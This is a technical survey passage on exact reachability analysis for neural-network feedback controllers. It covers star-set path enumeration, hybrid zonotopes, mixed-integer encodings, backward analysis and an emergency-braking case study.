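Together, the new stars contain exactly the states that the plant can reach in one step from the old star. Any state in the old star has the form $x=c+V\alpha$ for some $\alpha$ satisfying $P$. This $\alpha$ also satisfies some $P'_j$, so the network's command is $c'_j+V'_j\alpha$, and the $j$-th new star contains the next state. Conversely, any point of the $j$-th new star comes from an $\alpha$ that satisfies $P'_j$ and hence $P$, so $c+V\alpha$ is in the old star and the plant moves from there to that point. Applying the argument to every star in $R_k$ gives $R_{k+1}$, and induction extends it to the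 whole horizon.

The coefficients also show which initial states lead to unsafe ones. Suppose $x\le-2$ is unsafe at step 2. The piece $0.25\alpha$ never reaches this region, but the piece $2.25\alpha$ does when $\alpha\le-8/9$. Since $x_0=\alpha$, the complete set of initial states that lead to the unsafe region is $[-1,-8/9]$. For instance, $-0.9$ goes to $-1.35$ and then to $-2.025$, while $-0.88$ ends at $-1.98$. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) report in *NNV* that their tool computes such complete sets for closed loops as well as for single networks.

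Other methods also keep the link between state and command. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) uses a single set for all paths. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, which over-approximates, treats the whole loop as one computation from state to next state and bounds the result, instead of bounding the command first.

### The loop as a program

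In the following pseudocode, `paths` is the path enumeration for one pass through the network, without its test for unsafe outputs.

```
R[0] = list of stars that make up the start set
for k = 0, 1, ..., K:
    for each star (c, V, P) in R[k]:
        if P and "c + V*alpha is unsafe" has a solution alpha:
            return "unsafe", start state c0 + V0*alpha
    if k == K: return "safe"
    R[k+1] = empty list
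    for each star (c, V, P) in R[k]:
        for each (c', V', P') in paths(network, (c, V, P)):
            append (A*c + B*c', A*V + B*V', P') to R[k+1]
```

Here `c0` and `V0` belong to the start star from which the piece descends, so a program with several start stars must label each piece with its start star. To collect all bad starts, the program records the unsafe part of each piece and continues. The algorithm that Tran and colleagues printed needs one correction because it empties the list of successors inside the loop over pieces. Taken literally, this would discard the successors of every piece but the last.

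Without disturbances, a piece has as many coefficients at step 50 as at the start. Only its predicate grows, by one row for each split on its path. The bigger problem is the number of pieces, which can multiply at every step.

One can also view $K$ steps of the loop as a single deep network, with the plant's matrices as extra linear layers. The hidden layers must pass the state through unchanged, which takes one neuron per state variable in each layer. Each of these neurons computes $\max(0,x_i+M)$, with $M$ large enough that the neuron is always on and therefore never splits a set. A later layer subtracts $M$.

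The program can therefore process the pieces in any order. It can follow one piece through all $K$ steps before it returns to the others, which is a depth-first search over the whole horizon. Over-approximating tools sometimes compute the set at step $K$ directly from the start set, an approach that *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) calls one-shot reachability. Their result can differ from that of a step-by-step computation, because each step can add states the system can't reach and later steps can enlarge that error. Exact analysis adds no such states, so both methods give the same set.

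### Disturbances, sensors, limits and modes

Suppose a disturbance $w_k$ acts on the plant, $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k+Ew_k$, and takes values in a star $(c_w,V_w,P_w)$. Each step brings a fresh disturbance, so it gets fresh coefficients $\beta$. The next piece has

$$\text{centre } Ac+Bc'+Ec_w,\qquad \text{basis } [\,AV+BV'\;\;\;EV_w\,],\qquad \text{predicate } P'(\alpha)\wedge P_w(\beta).$$

This is a Minkowski sum, and it is exact because the disturbance doesn't depend on the state. At the next step, the network's input state depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so later splits can constrain both.

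With a disturbance between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, the two pieces of the example become $0.5\alpha+0.1\beta$ and $1.5\alpha+0.1\beta$, and $R_1=[-1.6,0.6]$. Both pieces now contain states on either side of zero, so each splits at the second step, giving four pieces and $R_2=[-2.5,0.4]$. If $x\le-2$ is unsafe at step 2, the starting states from which some disturbance causes a violation are $[-1,-7/9]$. Every disturbance causes a violation only from $x_0=-1$. An LP still returns a starting state together with disturbances that lead from it to the violation, but computing the complete set of bad starting states now requires a projection to remove the disturbance coefficients from the constraints, which can take a lot of computation when there are many coefficients.

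A controller often reads measurements $y=Cx$ instead of the full state. Path enumeration then starts from the star $(Cc,CV,P)$, while the program keeps $c$ and $V$ for the plant's update. States with the same measurement automatically get the same command.

Sensor noise has to be added to the network's input. If the controller in the example reads $x+0.1\gamma$ with $-1\le\gamma\le1$, the neuron is on where $\alpha+0.1\gamma\ge0$. The next state is $0.5\alpha-0.1\gamma$ there and $1.5\alpha$ elsewhere, so $R_1=[-1.5,0.6]$. The lower end is $-1.5$, rather than the $-1.6$ found with the disturbance on the plant, because the neuron is off at $x=-1$ for every $\gamma$, so the noise does not affect the next state there. If the same disturbance affects both sensor and plant, both must use the same coefficients for it.

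Actuator limits amount to two more neurons. Clipping a command $u$ to the range from $l$ to $h$ gives

$$l+\max(0,u-l)-\max(0,u-h).$$

*Reach-SDP* (2020) likewise puts the actuator limit inside the loop, by projecting the network's output onto the allowed commands. If the actuator in the example can't go below $-0.6$, initial states above 0.6 move to $1.5x-0.6$, the set splits into three pieces, and $R_1=[-1.5,0.9]$.

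If a switching plant's mode doesn't depend on the state, the program makes one copy of each piece for every mode possible at that step. If the mode depends on the state, the program splits each piece along the boundaries of the mode regions and applies each mode's formula to the part in its region. It can do this before passing the pieces through the network, so that each part follows fewer paths. If the mode also depends on the command, the program has to split the pieces after the network computes the command. Because the state and command share coefficients, a condition on both can be written as ordinary rows of the predicate.

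For example, suppose the plant follows $x_{k+1}=1.2x_k-0.3+u_k$ when $x_k<-1$ and the old equation elsewhere. The piece $1.5\alpha$ crosses $x=-1$ at $\alpha=-2/3$. The part below $-1$ moves to $1.8\alpha-0.3$, which covers $[-2.1,-1.5]$. The set of starts that reach $x\le-2$ at step 2 shrinks to $[-1,-17/18]$.

### Merging the pieces after each step

A program can stop the pieces from multiplying by replacing them after each step with their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. Each pass through the network then starts with a single set, so the running time grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

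Taking the convex hull adds no error in the scalar example, because the pieces join into one interval. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) points out that reachable sets in two or more dimensions are generally not convex. The hull of a non-convex set includes states the system cannot reach. For the slow car with a single neuron, the reachable set after one step is an arrowhead made of two triangles, which has area 1, while its hull has area 1.5.

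Taking the hull also loses the link to the initial states, because its new coefficients describe only the merged set. In the scalar example, merging after step 1 would still show that $x_2\le-2$ is possible, but the violation could be traced back only to $x_1\le-4/3$. A violation in a merged set may also be false. Xiang and colleagues took hulls at every step for a plant that alternates between two modes, with random matrices and four hidden neurons. They proved that the state avoids an unsafe square for five steps. Over ten steps the enclosure touched the square, though none of their 400 simulated trajectories entered it, so the analysis did not settle whether the state can reach the square.

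Computing the convex hull of many polytopes takes a lot of computation, so Tran and colleagues use the interval hull, the smallest axis-aligned box containing them, which requires two small linear programs for each variable of each polytope. For the arrowhead, this box runs from 0 to 2 in both distance and speed and has area 4. It includes a full-speed collision, at 0 m and 2 m/s, whereas in the exact set the car's speed is at most 1 m/s whenever the distance is half a metre or less.

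Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues encountered this limit in *Case Study*, where an underwater vehicle has to stay at least 2 m from the centre of an obstacle. Their loop contains a linear plant with eight state variables and three networks: one stands in for the sonar, one chooses the manoeuvre and one rescales the commands. They computed each network's outputs exactly for its given input set, but enclosed the plant's states in a box after every step. They proved the vehicle safe in three scenarios. In the fourth, it started within 17 m of the obstacle, heading towards it, and the result was inconclusive because the box touched the forbidden region at 11 seconds.

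### The emergency-braking study

The braking car was the first full test of the star method in a closed loop. Tran and colleagues fitted the car's linear equations to its behaviour in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They then ran the equations and the simulator from the same initial state and judged from a plot that the two agreed well.

They trained the controller with deep deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method in which one network acts and another estimates how much reward those actions will bring. Training took 1,000 episodes, with starting speeds between 90 and 100 km/h and the obstacle first visible at about 100 m. The analysis involves only the acting network, whose last neuron clips the braking command to the range from 0 to 1.

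The pairing problem comes up twice in each step of this loop. The network that converts braking into acceleration reads the braking command $T$ and the speed $v$, so the analysis must match each command with the right speed before it can match each acceleration with the right state. With stars, it stacks the two:

$$\begin{pmatrix}T\\v\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}c_T\\c_v\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}V_T\\V_v\end{pmatrix}\alpha,\qquad P'(\alpha).$$

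The earlier polyhedron method and an interval method combined every braking command with every speed. From starts near 97 m and 25 m/s, their enclosures became too loose to use after two steps. The exact star method completed 50 steps, or 3.3 seconds of driving, in about 14 minutes on a laptop. The table gives running times in seconds for the exact method and for the faster version that boxes the states after each step.

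| Steps | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | 12.5 | 32.2 | 163 | 400 | 532 | 831 |
| One box per step | 10.1 | 21.1 | 42.9 | 64.0 | 83.3 | 104 |

Tran and colleagues plot the growing number of stars without stating the counts. Boxing took about 2 seconds per step throughout, and the exact method took about 30 seconds per step towards the end, which suggests a rough estimate of tens of stars rather than thousands.

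They report that boxing caused almost no error in the first 45 steps and very little in the last five. But they measured error by comparing the smallest and largest values of each variable. A box can match those values and still contain combinations of distance and speed that the car never reaches.

The safety requirement compares the time to collision at the current acceleration with the time for full braking, approximately $v/12.5$ seconds. Because the time to collision is infinite for a car that will stop short of the obstacle, they used its inverse:

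$$\mathrm{TTC}^{-1}=\begin{cases} v/d & \text{if } a=0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{-a}{v-\sqrt{v^2+2ad}} & \text{if } a\neq0 \text{ and } v^2+2ad\ge0,\\[6pt] 0 & \text{if } a\neq0 \text{ and } v^2+2ad<0.\end{cases}$$

A car coasting at 25.5 m/s from 97 m away reaches the obstacle in 3.8 seconds, and full braking would take 2.04 seconds. If the car brakes at 2 m/s², it reaches the obstacle in 4.65 seconds. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it stops before the obstacle, and the inverse time to collision is zero.

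This part of the check was not exact. Tran and colleagues took the ranges of distance, speed and acceleration from the reachable sets and compared the worst inverse time to collision in those ranges with the requirement for the highest speed. The worst case combines the shortest distance, highest speed and gentlest braking, even if no reachable state has all three. This reintroduces the pairing error, but here it can only cause false alarms. The requirement held under this pessimistic check for 60 steps, twice the minimum they had set, which proves that the model meets it over those steps.

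They then searched for the highest safe speed at other distances. They divided the range from 10 to 100 m into nine bands and raised the speed limit in each until they could no longer prove safety over 50 steps. For comparison, the last column gives the highest speed from which full braking would stop the car within the distance at the near end of each band, using their stopping distance of $v^2/25$.

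| Starting distance (m) | Highest speed proved safe (m/s) | Limit under full braking (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 4 | 15.8 |
| 20–30 | 7 | 22.4 |
| 30–40 | 8 | 27.4 |
| 40–50 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 50–60 | 15 | 35.4 |
| 60–70 | 19 | 38.7 |
| 70–80 | 21 | 41.8 |
| 80–90 | 24 | 44.7 |
| 90–100 | 26 | 47.4 |

Tran and colleagues' check succeeded in this region, which they present as the entire region in which safety is guaranteed. Faster starts may also be safe. The check may fail for them because the controller brakes too gently at short range, but the check itself could also contribute to the failure. In the nearest band, for instance, it can combine the distance of a car that starts at 10 m with the milder braking of one that starts at 20 m.

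A car at 26 m/s can't cover 90 m in 50 steps, so the last row is informative only because the requirement is stricter than avoiding a crash.

Within the mathematical model, the passes through both networks and the plant's update were exact, but the boxes and the collision-time check were not. The proof does not cover how closely the model matches CARLA, and small differences between models and the systems they represent can matter. In the 2020 work on NNV, Tran and colleagues analysed a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons that has to keep its distance when the car ahead brakes hard. With a linear plant, they proved it safe over 5 seconds when the other car was initially travelling at 27 to 30 m/s. They then added a small friction term, which changes a car's steady acceleration by 0.045 m/s² at 30 m/s, and analysed the plant in continuous time. The same controller was now unsafe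 in every case they tried, which they attributed to its having been trained on the linear model.

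## Holding all paths in one mixed-integer set

The exact star method stores a separate set for every path through the controller, and the number of paths can grow exponentially over many steps. A hybrid zonotope stores all the paths in one set. It is a constrained zonotope with extra coefficients that can only be $-1$ or $1$:

$$Z=\{\,c+G^c\xi+G^b\beta\;:\;A^c\xi+A^b\beta=b,\;\; -1\le\xi_i\le1,\;\; \beta_j\in\{-1,1\}\,\}.$$

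The columns of $G^c$ are the continuous generators, and the columns of $G^b$ are the binary generators. Fixing every $\beta_j$ leaves only linear equations on the $\xi_i$, so each choice of values gives one polytope, which may be empty. With $n_b$ binary generators, the set is a union of up to $2^{n_b}$ polytopes. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) writes a whole network in this form, with one binary coefficient for each neuron.

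### From one neuron to the closed loop

The construction starts with the graph of a single ReLU, which consists of all pairs $(z,y)$ with $y=\max(0,z)$, for inputs $z$ from $-a$ to $a$. Take the parallelogram with corners $(-a,0)$, $(0,0)$, $(a,a)$ and $(0,a)$. The edge from $(-a,0)$ to $(0,0)$ and the edge from $(0,0)$ to $(a,a)$ together make up the graph. To remove the rest of the parallelogram, Ortiz and colleagues intersect it with two shifted copies of itself. The copy shifted by $(-a,-a)$ meets the original only along the flat edge, where the neuron is off. The copy shifted by $(a,0)$ meets it only along the sloping edge, where the neuron is on. A binary coefficient $\beta$ selects the copy, which gives

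$$z=\tfrac a2(\xi_1+\xi_2),\qquad y=\tfrac a2(1+\xi_1),$$
$$\xi_1+\xi_2=\xi_3+\xi_4+2\beta,\qquad 1+\xi_1=\xi_3+\beta .$$

One neuron therefore needs four continuous generators, one binary generator and two equations. The coefficients $\xi_3$ and $\xi_4$ locate the point inside the shifted copy. Since both lie between $-1$ and $1$, the two equations reduce to $\xi_1\le\beta\le\xi_2$. If $\beta=1$, then $\xi_2=1$ and $y=z$, with $0\le z\le a$. If $\beta=-1$, then $\xi_1=-1$ and $y=0$, with $-a\le z\le 0$.

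A network with $N$ neurons needs $N$ copies of this set, plus one equation per neuron to make its input equal the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The total is $4N$ continuous generators, $N$ binary generators and $3N$ equations. The result is the graph $F$ of the controller, the set of all pairs $(x,u)$ in which $u$ is the network's command in state $x$. The bound $a$ must be at least as large as the absolute value of every neuron's input. If $a$ is too small, $F$ omits some states, and a safety proof based on $F$ would not cover them.

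For a linear plant, one step of the loop is

$$R_{k+1}=\{\,Ax+Bu\;:\;(x,u)\in F,\;x\in R_k\,\}.$$

The program adds one equation per state variable to make the state in the pair equal a state in $R_k$, then applies the matrices $A$ and $B$. As in the star-based loop, each command stays paired with the state that produced it.

In the scalar loop from the star analysis, $x_{k+1}=1.5x_k-\max(0,x_k)$ with $x_0$ between $-1$ and $1$, the neuron's input is the state itself. With $a=1$, the next state is

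$$1.5\cdot\tfrac12(\xi_1+\xi_2)-\tfrac12(1+\xi_1)=0.25\,\xi_1+0.75\,\xi_2-0.5 .$$

Setting $\beta=1$ leaves $0.25\xi_1+0.25$, which covers $[0,0.5]$. Setting $\beta=-1$ leaves $0.75\xi_2-0.75$, which covers $[-1.5,0]$. This single set therefore contains both of the pieces found by path enumeration.

### How the description grows

Every step uses the same $F$ with fresh coefficients. According to Ortiz and colleagues, $k$ steps with $n$ state variables add

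$$4kN \text{ continuous generators},\qquad kN \text{ binary generators},\qquad k(n+3N)\text{ equations.}$$

A controller with 20 neurons and a plant with two state variables therefore add 800 continuous generators, 200 binary generators and 620 equations over ten steps. The formula leaves out the $n$ generators for the network's inputs, which Ortiz and colleagues count in their examples and which would add another 20 here. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) gave an earlier construction that was also exact, but its size grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

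Ortiz and colleagues tested their method on a double integrator, a point mass whose position $p$ and velocity $v$ follow

$$p_{k+1}=p_k+v_k+0.5u_k,\qquad v_{k+1}=v_k+u_k .$$

They designed a model predictive controller, which plans ten steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem and then applies only the first command. They recorded its commands for 10,201 states on a grid and trained a network with 8 and 4 hidden neurons to imitate them. The graph of this network has 50 continuous generators, 12 binary generators and 36 equations. The twelve binary coefficients allow 4,096 combinations, but only 32 satisfy the equations. Each of these corresponds to a flat facet of the surface that gives the command as a function of the state.

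The mass started between 2.5 and 3 in position and between $-0.25$ and $0.25$ in velocity. After five steps the set had 60 binary generators, which allow about $10^{18}$ combinations, but only eight of these were possible. Ortiz and colleagues also stacked the states of all the steps into one vector, which shows which part of the starting square leads to each of the eight sequences of affine control laws. A plot showed that every run ended inside a goal square of width 0.5 around the origin, and they note that a mixed-integer program could prove this.

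### Storage and search

Ortiz and colleagues contrast the linear growth of their hybrid zonotopes with star sets, whose complexity they describe as exponential. This compares the size of a hybrid zonotope with the worst case for star sets. Star sets have no binary variables, and the number of stars depends on how many paths actually occur. In the predictive-control example, the hybrid zonotope after five steps has more than 240 continuous coefficients, 60 binary ones and 190 equations. Path enumeration would produce eight stars, each with two coefficients and at most 11 inequalities (four for the starting square and up to seven for the splits). The list of stars is therefore smaller, and eight tiny linear programs are enough to check it against an unsafe region.

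The hybrid zonotope compares better with a star list as the number of possible paths grows. In another example, Ortiz and colleagues trained a network of 40 neurons to approximate $\cos x_1+\sin x_2$. Only 829 of its roughly $10^{12}$ on/off patterns can occur, so a star list would need 829 entries. The hybrid zonotope has 162 continuous generators, 40 binary generators and 120 equations.

But a compact description can still be slow to search, because checking whether a hybrid zonotope contains an unsafe state requires solving a mixed-integer program. A solver usually begins by letting each $\beta_j$ take any value between $-1$ and $1$. For a single neuron, this weakens the condition $\xi_1\le\beta\le\xi_2$ to $\xi_1\le\xi_2$ and enlarges the graph to the triangle with corners $(-a,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(a,a)$. The relaxed problem is a linear program. If it has no unsafe solution, the system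 is safe at that step. Otherwise the solver continues by branch and bound, splitting on one binary coefficient at a time.

In the worst case, the search still visits exponentially many patterns. *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) gives a bound of $2^N$ branches for a related method that splits neurons. The NP-hardness of a single pass through a ReLU network also applies to hybrid zonotopes, which are quick to build because the construction leaves the solver to work out later which combinations are possible.

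The choice of $a$ also affects the search. In the scalar example with $a=1$, the relaxed set after one step is $[-1.5,0.5]$, the same as the exact set. With $a=10$, the exact set is unchanged, but the relaxed set extends down to $-6$, so the solver would have to branch to prove that the state stays above $-2$.

### When to use each form

A single mixed-integer set is most useful for answering one safety question about a controller with very many possible paths. If the reachable states are far from the unsafe region, the solver may need only a few branches, whereas path enumeration follows every path of a safe system to the end. If only a few dozen paths are possible, the list of stars is usually better, because enumerating the paths and running later checks are both quick.

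A list of stars also has an advantage for checking many unsafe regions against the same reachable set. Once the program has enumerated the stars, each new region takes one small linear program per star. With a hybrid zonotope, each new region requires another mixed-integer search at every step of the horizon.

Plotting a hybrid zonotope requires finding all its nonempty polytopes, which loses the benefit of not listing them. A hybrid zonotope can also describe all the bad starting states compactly, but listing them as separate regions takes the same enumeration. A single counterexample is easier to get, because a solution of the mixed-integer program already contains the coefficients of a starting state.

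A hybrid zonotope has an advantage over path enumeration when the start set changes. The same graph $F$ works for any start set within its range, while path enumeration has to begin again if the new start set isn't inside the old one. Ortiz and colleagues tested a network that classifies handwritten digits as ones or sevens, keeping $F$ fixed while they gradually widened a box of allowed images around the average one and the average seven. Changes of about 0.3 standard deviations per pixel were enough to make the network misclassify some images.

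### Writing the whole loop as one program

One can also write the loop directly as a mixed-integer program, without representing any sets. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, did this for controllers with ReLU neurons. They built on the encoding of single networks by Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*. The usual encoding of a neuron with input $z$ and output $y$ has a variable $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

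$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le z+M\delta,\qquad y\le M(1-\delta).$$

The constant $M$ must be at least $|z|$. With $\delta=0$ the inequalities force $y=z$, and with $\delta=1$ they force $y=0$. The program contains one copy of the network and of the plant's equations for each step, and the state computed by each copy is the input to the following one. The first state must lie in the start set and the last in the unsafe set. Any solution is therefore a complete run between the two sets, and if there is no solution, the system can't reach the unsafe set at the final step.

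The direct encoding gives almost the same search problem as a hybrid zonotope. If $\delta$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities reduce to $y\ge0$, $y\ge z$ and $y\le(z+M)/2$, which describe the same triangle as before with $M$ in place of $a$. The main difference is that the direct encoding covers one question over one horizon, while a hybrid zonotope is a set that one can reuse for later steps or other questions.

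Akintunde and colleagues implemented the method in NSVerify, which accepts any plant that linear constraints with integer variables can describe. One of their examples is a cart on a frictionless track that stops if it would otherwise run past either end. Encoding this rule requires extra binary variables but no approximation. Their pendulum's equations of motion contain a sine, so they replace the equations with a piecewise linear approximation, and the result is exact only for that approximation.

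The later paper *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) lets the plant respond to a command in more than one way. Reachability is undecidable for these systems too, so the paper introduces a time-limited fragment of CTL, a logic that can describe what happens in every possible future or in at least one. Verification is decidable for this fragment. It is PSPACE-hard, and the paper's upper bound is coNEXPTIME, so it could be much harder than problems in PSPACE.

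### Working backwards from the unsafe set

Forward analysis computes where the allowed starts lead, while backward analysis begins with the unsafe set and computes which states lead into it. Suppose every state between $-3$ and $-2$ in the scalar loop is unsafe. Nonnegative states stay nonnegative and each step multiplies negative ones by $3/2$, so the state one step earlier must lie in $[-2,-4/3]$, and two steps earlier in $[-4/3,-8/9]$. The second interval overlaps the start set in $[-1,-8/9]$, the same set of bad starts that the star coefficients gave.

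Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, derived an exact formula for a linear plant with a ReLU controller, which they believe was the first. For a target set $T$,

$$P(T)=\{\,x\;:\;(x,u)\in F,\;\;Ax+Bu\in T\,\}.$$

A forward step restricts the state $x$ in the graph and keeps the next state $Ax+Bu$, while a backward step restricts the next state and keeps $x$. Neither direction requires inverting a matrix or listing paths, so the same graph works for both. Applying the formula $t$ times gives all the states that reach the target in exactly $t$ steps. The system is safe over the horizon if and only if none of these sets overlaps the start set and no start state is unsafe.

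The program needs a bounded region $X$ over which to build $F$, and $X$ must contain every state a run can visit before it reaches the target. The result would omit any run that left $X$ and came back. A larger $X$ avoids this, but more neurons can then switch on or off, so more paths are possible.

Zhang and colleagues build the ReLU graph from two line segments instead of shifted parallelograms. Each neuron then has six continuous generators instead of four, but still one binary generator. To test whether a backward set overlaps the start set, they minimize the largest absolute value of any continuous coefficient, subject to all the equations. If this minimum is above 1, the two sets share no state.

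In their first example, a 12-neuron network models a swinging pendulum without a separate controller. The program computed 50 backward sets in 0.891 seconds. RPM, a tool that lists the polytopes one by one, took 69.8 seconds to find the same sets. The formula, however, gives only the matrices of a hybrid zonotope, and finding which combinations of its binary coefficients are possible takes further work. The set five steps back has 60 binary coefficients, but only 31 combinations of their values satisfy the equations.

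The second example is a double integrator whose controller has hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons and a command limited to between $-1$ and $1$. Building five backward sets took 0.007 seconds, and solving the mixed-integer programs that proved the system safe took 0.560 seconds, 80 times as long. Two over-approximating methods gave false alarms on the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues expected backward analysis to find violations more efficiently when unsafe states are rare or hard to reach. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), two of them, Zhang and Xu, later recommended forward analysis for most safety proofs. The start set is usually much smaller than $X$, so a forward set tends to be simpler. They suggest using backward sets after a proof fails, to find the starting states that lead to the violation.

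For nonlinear plants and other activation functions, *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023) over-approximates the backward sets. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, also compute under-approximations, which contain only states that lead to the target. An under-approximation that overlaps the start set proves a violation, even though neither bound is exact. Their method combines backward and forward analysis, and they report that it does much better than earlier methods on a range of benchmarks.

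### Controllers with memory

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state between steps, so its command depends on earlier measurements as well as the current one. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) replace the recurrent network with an ordinary one that takes a sequence of measurements of a chosen length as input. They prove that the two networks give the same output for every sequence of that length. A mixed-integer program can then determine whether any property with a time limit holds, for example that a cart will be within 10 units of the start of its track after five steps.

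Two later papers go beyond a fixed time limit. In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio improve the encoding and add a sound algorithm for properties with no time limit. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti cover systems with several agents and any property in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing how a run develops over time.

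Zhang and Xu criticise unrolling because the replacement network grows quickly with the number of steps. They instead build a hybrid zonotope of pairs, each containing a start state and the state $t$ steps later. At each step, the hidden state from the previous step and the new input share coefficients, so both belong to the same run. Restricting the start state in these pairs gives the forward reachable set, and restricting the later state gives the backward one. Both sets are exact if all the neurons are ReLUs.

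The sets also need fewer binary coefficients than those in the 2023 papers, because only neurons that can switch get one. The program identifies these neurons by bounding each neuron's input with CROWN, a forerunner of alpha-beta-CROWN. If the bounds are loose, some neurons get a binary coefficient they don't need, but the sets remain exact.

Zhang and Xu also offer a relaxed version that limits the number of binary coefficients. If a neuron's input can range from $-l$ to $h$, its relaxation is a triangle of area $lh/2$. The program ranks the neurons of all layers and time steps by this area, keeps the exact graph for those with the largest triangles and relaxes the rest. Raising the limit never enlarges the resulting sets, which are over-approximations until the limit covers every neuron that can switch, when they become exact.

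They demonstrated this on two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables. A recurrent network with four neurons imitated the carts, and another with eight imitated a predictive controller. The number of neurons that could switch rose from three in the first set they computed to nine in the last, so a limit of nine gave exact results. A limit of two gave visibly larger sets.

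These sets are exact only for the network that approximates the carts. The carts' equations are linear, so an exact analysis could have used them directly and avoided the approximation error. Zhang and Xu also built a set of unsafe runs by taking the Cartesian product of the five sets of states that those runs pass through. This product combines states from different runs, so it includes sequences that the system can't produce. Their general definition avoids the problem by requiring each state to follow from the one before.

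Other recent work uses hybrid zonotopes for more than checking a finished controller. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses them during training. Zhang and Xu cite two more papers from 2025, one that extends the sets to convolutional networks and one that uses backward reachability to design controllers that reach a goal. There is still little evidence about large controllers. The largest network in the examples by Ortiz and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Zhang and Xu has 40 neurons, compared with 300 in each ACAS Xu network.

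## Predicting the cost and choosing what to do when paths multiply

Before running a long star-based analysis, an engineer can bound the number of paths by hand, estimate it with short trial runs, and change the method if the number is too high.

### Bounding the number of paths

A ReLU neuron in the first layer switches between on and off where its input, an affine function of the state, equals zero. With two state variables, these points form a straight line. A first layer of $n$ neurons therefore divides the plane with at most $n$ lines, and each region between the lines has a single on/off pattern.

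To count the regions, add the lines one at a time. The $m$-th line crosses each of the $m-1$ earlier lines at most once, so the crossings cut it into at most $m$ segments. Each segment divides one existing region in two, so the new line adds at most $m$ regions. Starting from one region, the whole plane, $n$ lines produce at most

$$1+(1+2+\dots+n)=1+n+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

regions. The first layer of the braking controller has 50 neurons and two inputs, so it has at most $1+50+1{,}225=1{,}276$ regions, although 50 neurons have about $10^{15}$ conceivable patterns.

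With $d$ dimensions, the lines become hyperplanes. A new hyperplane adds as many regions as the earlier ones cut it into, and it has only $d-1$ dimensions itself. The maximum $r(n,d)$ therefore satisfies $r(n,d)=r(n-1,d)+r(n-1,d-1)$, which gives

$$r(n,d)=\binom n0+\binom n1+\dots+\binom nd .$$

Here $d$ is the number of independent directions in which the network's input can vary, which may be smaller than the number of inputs. If the braking car always started at 97 m and only its speed were uncertain, $d$ would be 1 and the first layer would have at most 51 regions.

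Within one region of the first layer, that layer's output is an affine function of the input, so the second layer's neurons also switch along straight lines. The braking controller has 30 neurons in its second layer, and their lines cut each region into at most $1+30+435=466$ pieces. The two layers together therefore have at most $1{,}276\times466=594{,}616$ paths. Each further layer multiplies the bound by another factor, and $K$ steps of the loop raise the one-pass bound to the power $K$.

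Disturbances add dimensions, so a set that began as a line segment can spread into the plane. The factor for one layer stops growing once the set varies in as many directions as the network has inputs. But the number of possible sequences over several steps can keep growing, because a disturbance can push the same starting state onto different paths.

These bounds are often far too high. An ACAS Xu network with five inputs and 50 neurons per layer has at most 2,369,936 regions in its first layer and at most about $2\times10^{38}$ paths through all six layers. Only 338,600 paths occur for property 9. The bound is calculated as if all the hyperplanes of a layer cross inside every region left by the previous layer, which rarely happens.

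For some networks, the region count helps bound the running time. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry prove that the time to verify a network with one hidden layer grows only polynomially with its number of neurons $n$ if the number of inputs is fixed. Having few regions isn't enough to guarantee this, because the verifier must also find which of the $2^n$ activation patterns are possible. They use a known algorithm that moves through the regions of a hyperplane arrangement in polynomial time, and solve one linear program per region for each output constraint.

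They prove the same for two-level lattice networks, which compute a maximum of minimums of affine formulas. With $N$ formulas, the order of their values can change only where two of them are equal, which gives at most $N(N-1)/2$ hyperplanes. Within each region between these hyperplanes, the order is fixed, so the same formula supplies the output.

The running time is still exponential in the number of inputs, so neither theorem conflicts with the NP-completeness of the general problem. Ferlez and Shoukry also caution that the result concerns a network's size, not the complexity of the function it computes. The number of affine pieces in some deep networks grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and a lattice network that computes the same function would need exponentially many neurons.

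### Trial runs

Simulation gives a quick lower bound on the number of paths. Each simulated run follows one path, so the program can record which neurons are on at every step and count the different sequences. If 100,000 random runs produce 60,000 different sequences, the exact analysis must follow at least that many paths, and probably many more.

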